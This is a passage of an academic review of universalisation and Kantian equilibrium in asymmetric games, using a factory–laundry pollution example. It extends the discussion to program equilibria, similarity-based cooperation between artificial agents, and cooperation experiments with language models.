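- factory: 3(s/3) − 2(s/2) = 0
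- laundry: 5(s/2) − 3(s/3) = 3s/2

The laundry wants s to be as large as possible. The limit is 2, because the factory then filters with certainty. At that limit the laundry pays with probability 2/3 and the payoffs are (0, 3), so the factory gains nothing over the Nash equilibrium. The factory is also indifferent between all values of s and might as well dump. If it dumps while the laundry pays with probability 2/3, the laundry loses 2.

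The factory gains nothing because a payment only moves money. The factory receives whatever the laundry sacrifices, and the rule sets that amount equal to what the factory spends on filtering. The same happens in the continuous game once we cap the payment, say at €10,000. Without a cap, the factory has no best payoff from which to measure. A payment of t then matches abatement that costs the factory t, so the factory always ends up with 0. The laundry wants 2 tonnes of abatement, pays €2,000 and keeps the entire gain of 6.

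Salonia also allows other measures of sacrifice, such as having each player give up the same fraction z of its best payoff. In the discrete game without moving, the factory would then filter with probability 3z/2 and the laundry would pay with probability 5z/3, which gives them 2z and 2.5z. Both want z to be 0.6, the highest possible value, and both now gain, with payoffs of (1.2, 1.5). But a fraction depends on what counts as zero. If the laundry added 10 of income from elsewhere to all its payoffs, the same fraction would be a much larger sacrifice, and the laundry would want z to be 0.

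If the laundry can move, the matching is no longer unique. It costs the laundry 3 to pay with certainty, and also 3 on average to move with probability 3/4 and otherwise stay without paying. Salonia's definition assumes that such ties don't occur.

### Likeness relations that are not tight

Grillo objects that Salonia calculates each sacrifice separately, holding the other player's action fixed, so the outcome when the players act together may be quite unequal. In the discrete game, for example, both players sacrifice 2, but the factory ends up 3 below its best payoff and the laundry only 2 below its own.

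Grillo therefore judges the actions together. He defines a likeness relation as a set of profiles, and the actions within each of these profiles count as alike. With three or more players, whether two players' actions are alike depends on what the others do.

A relation has *full domain* if every action of every player appears in at least one of its profiles. It is *functional* if no action appears in more than one profile. A tight relation has both properties, so each player must have as many actions as the relation has profiles. The discrete game therefore can't have a tight relation.

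If the relation isn't tight, Grillo needs two more rules. First, a player may choose only actions that have a match. Second, if an action has several matches, a *selection* specifies which of them she expects. Each player then picks the action that is best for her if the others respond with the matches she expects. The result is *consistent* if the chosen actions are alike and each player correctly expected the others' actions.

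Both requirements are needed. In the battle of the sexes with the events matched by name, Ann goes to the dance and Ben to the boxing, so their actions aren't alike. In another of Grillo's examples, the players reach a cooperative outcome, choosing actions that are alike and getting 2 each, but they do so because each wrongly expected a different match that would have given her 3 and the other player 1.

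### Equal gains over the Nash equilibrium

The remaining question is which profiles belong in the relation. In *Cooperation through universalistic morality*, Grillo (2021) proposed treating strategies as equivalent if playing them together gives everyone the same gain over some reference outcome, and applied the idea to public goods and costly voting. The 2026 paper uses the Nash equilibrium as the reference outcome, which must be unique or at least the obvious one.

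The table shows each player's gain in the discrete game over the payoffs of dump and move, (0, 1), with the factory's gain first.

| | Laundry pays nothing | Laundry pays | Laundry moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory dumps** | 0, −1 | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Factory filters** | −2, 4 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |

The gains are equal in only two cells, so dumping matches moving and filtering matches paying. Both players prefer the second pair, which gives the factory 1 rather than 0 and the laundry 2 rather than 1, so the factory filters and the laundry pays. The laundry can't choose to pay nothing, because that action has no match. This matters because a laundry that expected the factory to filter would be tempted to pay nothing.

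Grillo proves that players who universalise in this way can coordinate on a profile if and only if its payoffs are those of the egalitarian bargaining solution, with the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Everybody gains, unless the solution is the Nash equilibrium itself. Among the profiles that give every player the same gain over the Nash equilibrium, all players want the one with the largest gain they can reach.

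That point is efficient if the possible payoffs meet two conditions. First, if a list of payoffs is possible, so is every list that gives nobody more. Second, on the outer boundary of the possible payoffs, nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The six cells of the discrete game don't meet the first condition, and the good result there depends on the exact numbers. If filtering cost 2.1 rather than 2, the gains from filter and pay would be 0.9 and 1. The two actions would no longer be alike, and the players would be stuck at dump and move, although both would still prefer filter and pay. If they could randomise, the laundry would pay, the factory would filter about 98.6% of the time, and each would gain about 0.93. Grillo restricts his paper to choices without randomising but says that the framework extends to randomised ones.

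In the continuous game, the Nash payoffs are (0, 0). The gains are equal when t − a²/2 = 6a − a² − t, or

t = 3a − a²/4.

So 1 tonne of abatement matches a payment of €2,750, which gives each player 2.25. Along this curve each player's payoff is 3a − (3/4)a², which is largest at a = 2, where the payment is €5,000 and each player gets 3. Earlier methods also reached this division, but only after somebody chose a fixed fee or an unusual measure of abatement, whereas here the payoffs determine the matching.

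In Grillo's public-good game with incomes of 1 and 3, the players gain equally over the Nash equilibrium when the poorer one contributes 0.1875 and the richer one 1.8125. Their payoffs are then 1.625 and 2.375, a gain of 0.125 each. When both contribute the same share of their income, the poorer player loses 0.5.

The relation in this game isn't a function, because the poorer player's 0.1875 matches both 1.8125 and 0.1875 from the richer player. If both played 0.1875, each would be about 1.20 worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. Grillo assumes that the poorer player expects 1.8125. This assumption doesn't favour any player, because replacing one match with another always changes every player's payoff by the same amount.

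The table compares equal gains with Roemer's scaling for the two countries that cut emissions. The first two rows give Sloev and Lianos's results for the multiplicative rule. The third row, calculated for this report, gives the result of Grillo's rule for the same payoffs.

| What counts as acting alike | Spending | Payoffs | Gains over Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling cuts by the same factor | 1.52, 1.88 | 2.19, 1.83 | 0.69, 0.03 |
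| Scaling spending by the same factor | 1.66, 1.66 | 2.03, 2.03 | 0.53, 0.23 |
| Equal gains | 1.80, 1.50 | 1.89, 2.19 | 0.39, 0.39 |

Under equal gains, each country happens to spend 1 more than it would alone. Both scaling rules benefit both countries in this case, but the first gives almost all the gain to the country with cheap abatement. Grillo makes this complaint about Roemer's theory in general, because equal proportional changes can have very unequal consequences.

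Whether equal gains are fair depends on the starting point from which we measure them. Grillo accepts this, and expects people to find an equal division more compelling when they regard the uncooperative outcome as a fair benchmark. In the continuous game, the factory dumps freely at the benchmark, so it receives €5,000 for abatement that costs it €2,000. A laundry that thinks it has a right to clean water would reject that starting point. Sloev and Lianos also start from the Nash equilibrium when they move the zero of a Kantian's scale, but they measure changes in contributions rather than payoffs.

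### Any division of the gains can pass the test

The proof also works when the gains are unequal. If the line rose 5 units for the factory for every 1 for the laundry, the players would still agree on the highest point. Grillo uses this to generalise the theory. If the players have a particular profile in mind as the target of their cooperation, actions are alike when together they give the players gains in the same proportions as the target does. Any efficient profile that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium can serve as the target, and universalising players will then choose it.

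For example, let the target in the continuous game be 2 tonnes for a payment of €7,000, which gives the factory 5 and the laundry 1. The matching becomes

t = 5a − (3/4)a².

The factory's payoff along this curve is 5a − (5/4)a², and the laundry's is a − a²/4. Both payoffs are largest at a = 2 tonnes, so both players want everyone to "act alike". The laundry then pays €7,000, whereas it would have paid €3,000 with a different target.

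*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) gives a parallel result for Roemer's theory. It examines how much of the set of efficient outcomes Kantian players can reach if somebody chooses a suitable way of measuring their strategies, and it derives explicit formulas for such a measure from the payoffs and the target efficient point. The paper recommends this method for a designer or a society with a particular goal, such as the highest total payoff or Nash's bargaining solution. The flexibility is useful for that purpose, but it is a weakness in an account of what a factory morally ought to do, because the players' reasoning doesn't determine which efficient outcome to choose.

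### What the players must be able to compare

If payoffs measure well-being, judging gains to be equal requires an interpersonal comparison. Doubling the laundry's payoffs in the discrete game means that the factory gains 1 and the laundry gains 2 from filter and pay. Because these gains are no longer equal, the players stay at dump and move. In the continuous game, the same change raises the payment to €6,000 and gives the factory 4 of the 6. If payoffs are amounts of money, the players can compare them without knowing how much each cares about money, but they still have to accept that equal sums are equal gains.

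How precisely the players must compare their payoffs depends on the Nash equilibrium. When it gives everyone the same payoff, as in the continuous game, the players need only judge whether one of them is better off than the other, because equal gains then mean equal payoffs. In the discrete game, the factory starts from 0 and the laundry from 1, so the players must be able to compare gains and know that the factory's gain from 0 to 1 is as large as the laundry's from 1 to 2.

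Fixed proportions avoid the comparison if the players choose the target by a rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility, such as Nash's bargaining solution. In the continuous game that target is 2 tonnes and €5,000, and doubling the laundry's payoffs doesn't change it. Utility must still be cardinal, so that "half of the gain at the target" is meaningful for each player separately, and the players must have agreed on the target beforehand. Grillo concedes that this agreement already requires some coordination.

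He also considers whether rankings alone could define likeness. He suggests that in a simple discrete game, we might treat the actions in a profile as alike if the profile is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium, provided that all such profiles can be ordered so that each is better for everyone than the last. The discrete game has only one such profile, filter and pay, so rankings are enough there. For two players with a continuous range of outcomes, Shapley's impossibility result rules out this approach.

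Salonia faces the same criticism for relying on interpersonal comparisons and answers that universalisation always requires some comparison between people. Someone behind the veil of ignorance compares the utilities of the two roles, while Roemer's players compare actions. Salonia, like Sher, argues that these actions must have a numerical meaning common to all players. We don't notice the need for comparison in symmetric games because "same action" and "same utility" are both easy to recognise.

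The part about Roemer is somewhat too strong, because the multiplicative rule works without a common unit. Sloev and Lianos show that raising everyone's measure to the same power also leaves the rule's equilibrium condition unchanged. The players still have to agree on which changes are proportionally equal, but they compare changes in tonnes and euros and don't need to know how well off anyone is.

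Under equal sacrifice, the scale used to compare payoffs can decide whether the players cooperate at all. If we double the laundry's payoffs in the discrete game without moving, a sacrifice of s means paying with probability s/6. The factory then recovers only half of its filtering costs, so it prefers s to be 0 and dumps. The laundry still prefers s to be 2 and pays with probability 1/3, so it loses 1 in the original units. Salonia recognises that differences in the scale of utility can make equal sacrifices impossible, and suggests rescaling the utilities first. He notes a resemblance to the bargaining solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which adjusts for scale by giving each player the same fraction of the most she could gain.

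### Whether universalisation still does any work

When the relation contains only profiles in which everyone's gains rise together, the players have no conflict. Each would choose the same profile whether she cared only about herself, only about the other player or only about the total gain. The choice of relation has already settled how they divide the gain, and maximisation only selects the profile with the largest gains. In this respect the theory restates a bargaining solution, which Grillo's own theorem identifies.

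Unlike the bargaining theories, Grillo's approach doesn't require a contract between the factory and the laundry. A factory that universalises chooses to filter because it would get 0 rather than 1 if both it and the laundry held back. But Grillo assumes that the factory reasons this way and doesn't give it a reason to start. He says the result isn't meant as a prediction, since people may weigh the moral principle against other considerations. As indirect support, he cites experiments in which people often settle on equal division.

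We can use Salonia's formula to calculate how much weight the factory must give the imagined outcome before it filters. Suppose it uses Grillo's matching but gives that outcome a weight of only κ. Filtering lowers its actual payoff by 2, whatever the laundry does, and raises its imagined payoff by 1, so it filters only if κ is above 2/3. We can't do the same for the laundry without adding to the relation, because Salonia's function must give every action a match and paying nothing has none.

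A team that maximises the smallest gain of any member could reach the same outcomes, and it does better where the two approaches differ. When filtering costs 2.1 and nobody can randomise, the team still chooses filter and pay, while players who insist on exactly equal gains stay at dump and move. Grillo's players could avoid this by taking filter and pay as their target, but they would first need to pick it out, as the team does.

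Judging likeness by payoffs also requires the players to know far more about each other. Grillo's factory must know what clean water is worth to the laundry before it can tell which payment corresponds to 2 tonnes of abatement. By contrast, someone deciding whether to recycle knows what it would mean for her neighbours to do the same, even if she doesn't know how much they value it. In a multiplicative equilibrium, each player can check from her own payoff alone whether she would like everyone to do 10% more.

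A mistake about this can be expensive. Suppose the factory in the continuous game believes that the laundry's benefit from a tonnes is 9a − a², but the true benefit is 6a − a². The factory would abate 3 tonnes and expect a matching payment of €11,250. The laundry knows its own benefit and assumes the factory knows it too, so it would pay €5,000. The factory would gain 0.5 instead of 3, and the laundry would gain 4.

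## Artificial agents with different action sets, 2004 to 2026

Two computer programs have an advantage over two managers, because each can read the other's code and work out what it will do. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein studied this possibility between 1984 and 1998, and in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz based an equilibrium concept on it. His concept gives the factory and the laundry a new kind of common strategy space, because they can submit the same program even though they can't take the same action.

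### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a program to act for her. The program receives the text of the other player's program and returns one of its own player's actions. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the players have the same actions, but only "for simplicity's sake". The definition also works when each player has her own set of actions.

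Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. A version for the discrete game also needs its role as an input.

| | Other program is identical | Other program is different |
|---|---|---|
| **As the factory** | filter | dump |
| **As the laundry** | pay | move |

If both players submit this program, they get (1, 2). If the factory submits a program with any other text, the laundry moves and the factory gets at most 0. If the laundry submits a program with any other text, the factory dumps and the laundry gets at most 1. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium.

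This avoids the causal objection to dependency equilibrium. The factory's choice of program affects what the laundry does, so a causal decision theorist would also submit the cooperative program. But the players must be unable to change their programs after submitting them. If the factory could secretly replace its program after the laundry's program had read it, the factory would dump.

The shared space of programs matters less here than it seems, because the factory and the laundry could reach the same equilibrium with two different programs, each written to recognise the other. The new game does have a diagonal, where both players submit the same program, so we can also ask Roemer's question of which program each player would most like both to submit. The factory would choose one that dumps as the factory and pays as the laundry. The laundry would choose one that filters as the factory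 and pays nothing as the laundry. They disagree, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. Players in the role lottery could agree on such a plan only because they didn't know which role they would have.

Many outcomes can be program equilibria. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other player can force on her when she responds as well as she can. By the *folk theorem* for program games, a pair of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if the players' actions can produce it and each player gets at least her minimax payoff. In the discrete game, the minimax payoffs are 0 and 1. Filter and pay qualifies, but so does (0, 3), where the factory always filters and the laundry pays two-thirds of the time, and (1.4, 1), where the laundry always pays and the factory filters 80% of the time. In the continuous game, the theorem allows every combination of abatement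 and payment that gives both players at least 0, as dependency equilibrium did.

### When the texts differ

Programs that compare texts are fragile. If one player adds a space to her program, the texts no longer match and both players defect.

One repair is to have each program look for a proof of what the other will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), a program by Andrew Critch and colleagues. It searches all proofs up to some length and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though this looks circular because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will.

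The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Suppose the factory's program filters if it finds a proof that the laundry will pay, and otherwise dumps. The laundry's program pays if it finds a proof that the factory will filter, and otherwise moves. Now take the statement "the factory filters and the laundry pays". If it had a proof, both programs would find it, and the statement would be true. The system can prove this much by examining the programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. The programs find the proof and the players get (1, 2). (Because real programs can't search forever, the full argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

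These two programs don't need similar texts or a common action. They also can't be exploited if the system proves only true statements, since the laundry then never pays a factory that dumps.

Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind. They also studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. If the distribution gives no information about the other program, the players face the original game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation.

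The other repair is to have each program simulate the other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because one of them eventually cooperates without running a simulation, and every program before it in the chain of simulations copies that.

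The factory's program can't copy "pay", so somebody has to write a translation table, which is a likeness relation in the form of code. The factory could filter if the simulated laundry pays and dump otherwise, while the laundry pays if the simulated factory filters and moves otherwise. This again gives (1, 2), and it is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/3. If ε were larger, the laundry would pay so often without checking that the factory would do better to dump.

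### Two fair programs that fail to agree

All these programs were written to reach the same outcome, in which the factory filters and the laundry pays. Suppose instead that, in the continuous game, the factory's program abates 2 tonnes only if it can prove that the laundry will pay €7,000, while the laundry's program pays at most €3,000. The two don't trade, even though each program can work out exactly what the other will do.

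*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) in the first time slot, (1, 3) in the second and (1, 1) in the third. If the assistants choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that never compromises. The best reply is then a program that never compromises, but if both sides submit one, they don't meet.

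Their partial remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement instead. In the example, they could replace "no meeting" with the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player expects to do at least as well with some program that renegotiates as with any that doesn't, provided she expects nobody to punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

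Under similar assumptions, they show that players can guarantee themselves their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each player. In the continuous game it is 0, even if we count only the efficient agreements that neither side would refuse.

The two sides may disagree because they have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the battle of the sexes in which the two ways of meeting give payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first has the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Nash's product of gains is largest if the players toss a shared coin, which gives (3, 1.5) on average. Each outcome follows from a respectable principle, but agents that follow different principles may fail to coordinate.

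Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play repeated games together. The agents typically cooperated in games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several efficient outcomes that the agents ranked differently, they did somewhat worse if they had learned the same principle for choosing an outcome, and much worse if they had learned different principles.

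They then built agents that could switch between principles. In the repeated battle of the sexes, these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no principle in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit an agent that accepts either of two principles, because the agent ends up following the one its partner insists on.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark in which language models play a variant of the board game Diplomacy, includes the same kind of conflict. In a simplified version, two players border the same neutral province. Letting either player have it is an efficient equilibrium, but each wants it for themselves.

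The players in the battle of the sexes have the same two actions, so this problem doesn't come from different action sets. It also arises between the factory and the laundry. Doubling the laundry's payoffs raises the payment to €6,000 under the rule of equal gains but leaves it at €5,000 under Nash's solution. A factory program that uses the first rule and a laundry program that uses the second wouldn't trade, although both would prefer either payment to no trade.

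### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents can rarely read each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that see only one number, which measures how different their policies are. A policy specifies what to do at each level of difference. Under the simplest kind, the agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects if it is above.

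In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold by a small amount d, her agent defects with probability 2d, because its threshold is stricter and the gap has grown. Only the larger gap affects the other agent, so it defects with probability d. On average, she gains 2d and loses 3d, so lowering the threshold leaves her worse off.

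We can give the factory and the laundry thresholds too. The factory filters when its reading is below its threshold and dumps when it is above, while the laundry pays below its own threshold and moves above it. If both thresholds are 1, the factory gets 1 and the laundry gets 2. This isn't an equilibrium, because the factory can get 1.5 by lowering its threshold to 1/2. It then never filters, but the laundry still pays half the time. To restore the equilibrium, we can make the laundry's reading rise twice as fast with the gap. The laundry then pays as often as the factory filters, so the factory no longer gains by lowering its threshold.

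The measure of difference has to suit the payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any two action sets. With the right measure, any profile that gives each player at least her minimax payoff can result from an equilibrium. The proof uses an extreme measure that is 0 if the players submit two particular policies and 1 otherwise, so "similar" means only that both players have submitted those policies.

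To rule out such artificial measures, they require, among other things, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. They then prove that if the game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The main step is that a player who gets less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

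The continuous game meets the condition about fixed amounts, because abatement and payment affect the payoffs separately. But it isn't symmetric, and the factory can't copy a policy of paying. Oesterheld and colleagues note that similarity can be defined in many ways, especially in asymmetric games.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. They first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks, then trained pairs of networks against each other. Of 28 pairs, 26 learned to cooperate partly. The average payoff across all runs was about −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −5. Without the first stage, the networks generally learned to defect. That stage also depends on symmetry, because a copy of the factory's network can't play the laundry's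 role unless somebody has built it for both roles.

### Kantian programs and the search for symmetry

Few researchers have asked whether artificial agents could use Kantian equilibrium in arbitrary games. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)*, Istrate (2021) wanted a concept that fits realistic behaviour, does not require agents to know much, and is easy to specify and compute. He concluded that a general and practical version may not exist.

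One obstacle is computation. Istrate shows that when players must all choose at random with the same probabilities, finding the best probabilities is hard in general, even in symmetric two-player games. The proof uses a connection to a game in which two players each pick a person from a large group, and both get 1 if they pick two different people who know each other. The best shared strategy is to choose evenly among the largest set of people who all know one another. If that set has four people, the players succeed three-quarters of the time. But no known method finds the largest set quickly in every large group.

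A second obstacle is that several actions may be equally good for everyone to take. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, the longer version of his paper, calculates how much players can lose by choosing among them independently. With r such actions and k players, they may get as little as 1/r^(k−1) of the best payoff. For example, two players choosing between two such actions may get only half of the best payoff, and five players choosing among three may get only 1/81 of it.

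Istrate addresses this by having all players run a common program that can exchange random numbers. In the battle of the sexes, Ann and Ben each toss a coin and tell each other the result. They go to the dance if the coins match and to the boxing if they don't, which has the same effect as a shared coin toss. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, each of the twenty people draws a number from 0 to 19, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 20 determines who sends the telegram. Somebody always wins, whereas independent lotteries succeeded only 38% of the time.

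This works because the program can tell the players apart. If programs could use that ability without restriction, the concept would not rule out any efficient profile. A common program could, for example, have the first player cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second defect. All three efficient cells of the discrete game would also qualify. Istrate therefore allows programs to use the players' identities only in ways that treat symmetric players alike. This limits his definition to games with a suitable symmetry and identical action sets. He notes that extending it would require defining what it means for agents with different actions to "take the same course of action".

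A computer can look for a symmetry by renaming the players and actions and checking whether all the payoffs stay the same. In the battle of the sexes, it would find that swapping Ann with Ben and the dance with the boxing leaves the game unchanged. Roemer introduced this matching of favourite with favourite by hand. If two players have m actions each, there are (m!)² ways to rename the actions when the players change places, or 14,400 for five actions. The search can be much shorter because an action can only replace one with the same set of payoffs. A computer can also represent the game as a network of players, actions and outcomes, then use standard software to find the network's symmetries.

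The search fails for the discrete game because the players have different numbers of actions. When the laundry can't move, the program finds a symmetry only if we set it to compare rankings rather than payoffs.

When there is no symmetry, an agent can fall back on rules that use only payoffs. Istrate lists several that computers can apply efficiently. One picks the outcome that minimises the larger of two shares, where each player's share is the fraction of efficient outcomes that player would prefer to the one picked. In the discrete game this selects filter and pay, which is the second-best of the three efficient cells for both players. Another rule maximises the expected payoff of the worse-off player. If lotteries are possible, the laundry always pays and the factory filters six-sevenths of the time, which gives each 9/7. These rules compare outcomes directly, so the agents no longer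 ask what would happen if everyone acted alike.

### Sharing a network

Developers sometimes train one neural network to control several agents with different actions. For the discrete game, the network could have five outputs, one for each action, and an input indicating whether it is playing the factory or the laundry. In each role, the software ignores the outputs that don't apply, a method called padding the action sets.

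Both agents then use the same parameters, but we can't infer from this which of their actions are alike. The network could learn any of the six combinations, and we could reorder the outputs without changing the game.

Using one network for both agents also doesn't give them a reason to cooperate. When the network plays the factory, it learns from the factory's rewards, and dumping always brings 2 more than filtering. If the network can distinguish the two roles, we should expect it to learn to dump and move, as two separate networks would. If the developers instead reward it for the total payoff, it may learn to filter and stay, but that would be due to the reward, which could also be used to train two separate networks.

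A shared network makes prediction easier. If an agent knows that the other uses the same network and knows what the other observes, it can run the network with the other role's label to see what the other would choose. Cooperation also requires the agent's behaviour to depend on this prediction.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies agents whose behavior depends on each other's parameters. Each player chooses a parameter θ for its agent, and the agent's probability of cooperating rises with its own θ plus γ times the other agent's θ. γ measures how strongly each agent responds to the other's parameter. The paper's general definition allows different action sets, but its main results are for symmetric games with two actions.

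They calculate the value of γ at which selfish learning, starting from an even chance of each action, begins to move towards cooperation. This value is 1/2 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The same calculation works for the factory and the laundry if the laundry can't move. When the factory raises its parameter slightly, it filters more often, at a cost of 2 each time, and the frequency with which the laundry pays rises by γ times as much. So the factory learns to filter if 3γ > 2, or γ > 2/3, and the laundry learns to pay if 5γ > 3, or γ > 3/5. These are the same thresholds as for evidential reasoning, but here the dependence between the two choices is designed into the agents. The designer must also decide that a higher parameter means more filtering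 for one agent and more paying for the other.

Todorov and colleagues also let networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the critical value reached high joint payoffs. Those that started with no response didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although they could represent cooperative behaviour.

### Language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether agents with the same choices will cooperate. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts groups of language-model agents in charge of a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents managed the resource better when their prompts used universalisation, which meant telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Every agent chose from the same set of amounts, as in the fishery of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

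In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate with agents they believe to be similar. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the level from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers from each model at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

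Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never above that level. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoffs, and they used arguments like Hofstadter's more often as similarity increased. This suggests that many of the models cooperated because they took their own choice as evidence of the other player's.

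The models sometimes relied on very poor evidence. In another version, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

The models then played each other with scores calculated from their actual answers to various tests. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, the models obtained about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. With scores based on difficult exam questions, on which their answers differed much more, they defected almost every time.

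Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour with a *similarity equilibrium*, in which a player who considers changing her action assumes that each other player will make the same change with a probability equal to that player's similarity to her. With two players, this is the same condition as an equilibrium between two copies of *Homo moralis* whose degree of morality equals the similarity score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation is a similarity equilibrium if the score is at least 50%.

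The definition covers only symmetric games, because the other player has to be able to make "the same change". A factory that learns it is 90% similar to a laundry can't apply the definition without knowing which change by the laundry corresponds to its own filtering. The similarity score might reflect a shared language model or similar answers to moral questions, but neither identifies the matching action.

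None of these experiments tests universalisation between agents with different actions, but the continuous game could be used to do so. An experimenter could tell one copy of a language model that it runs the factory and another that it runs the laundry, ask each to do what it would want everyone to do, and record how much payment each treats as the counterpart of abating 2 tonnes. If the factory's copy answered €7,000 and the laundry's answered €3,000, both could be following the instruction and still differ on what it required.
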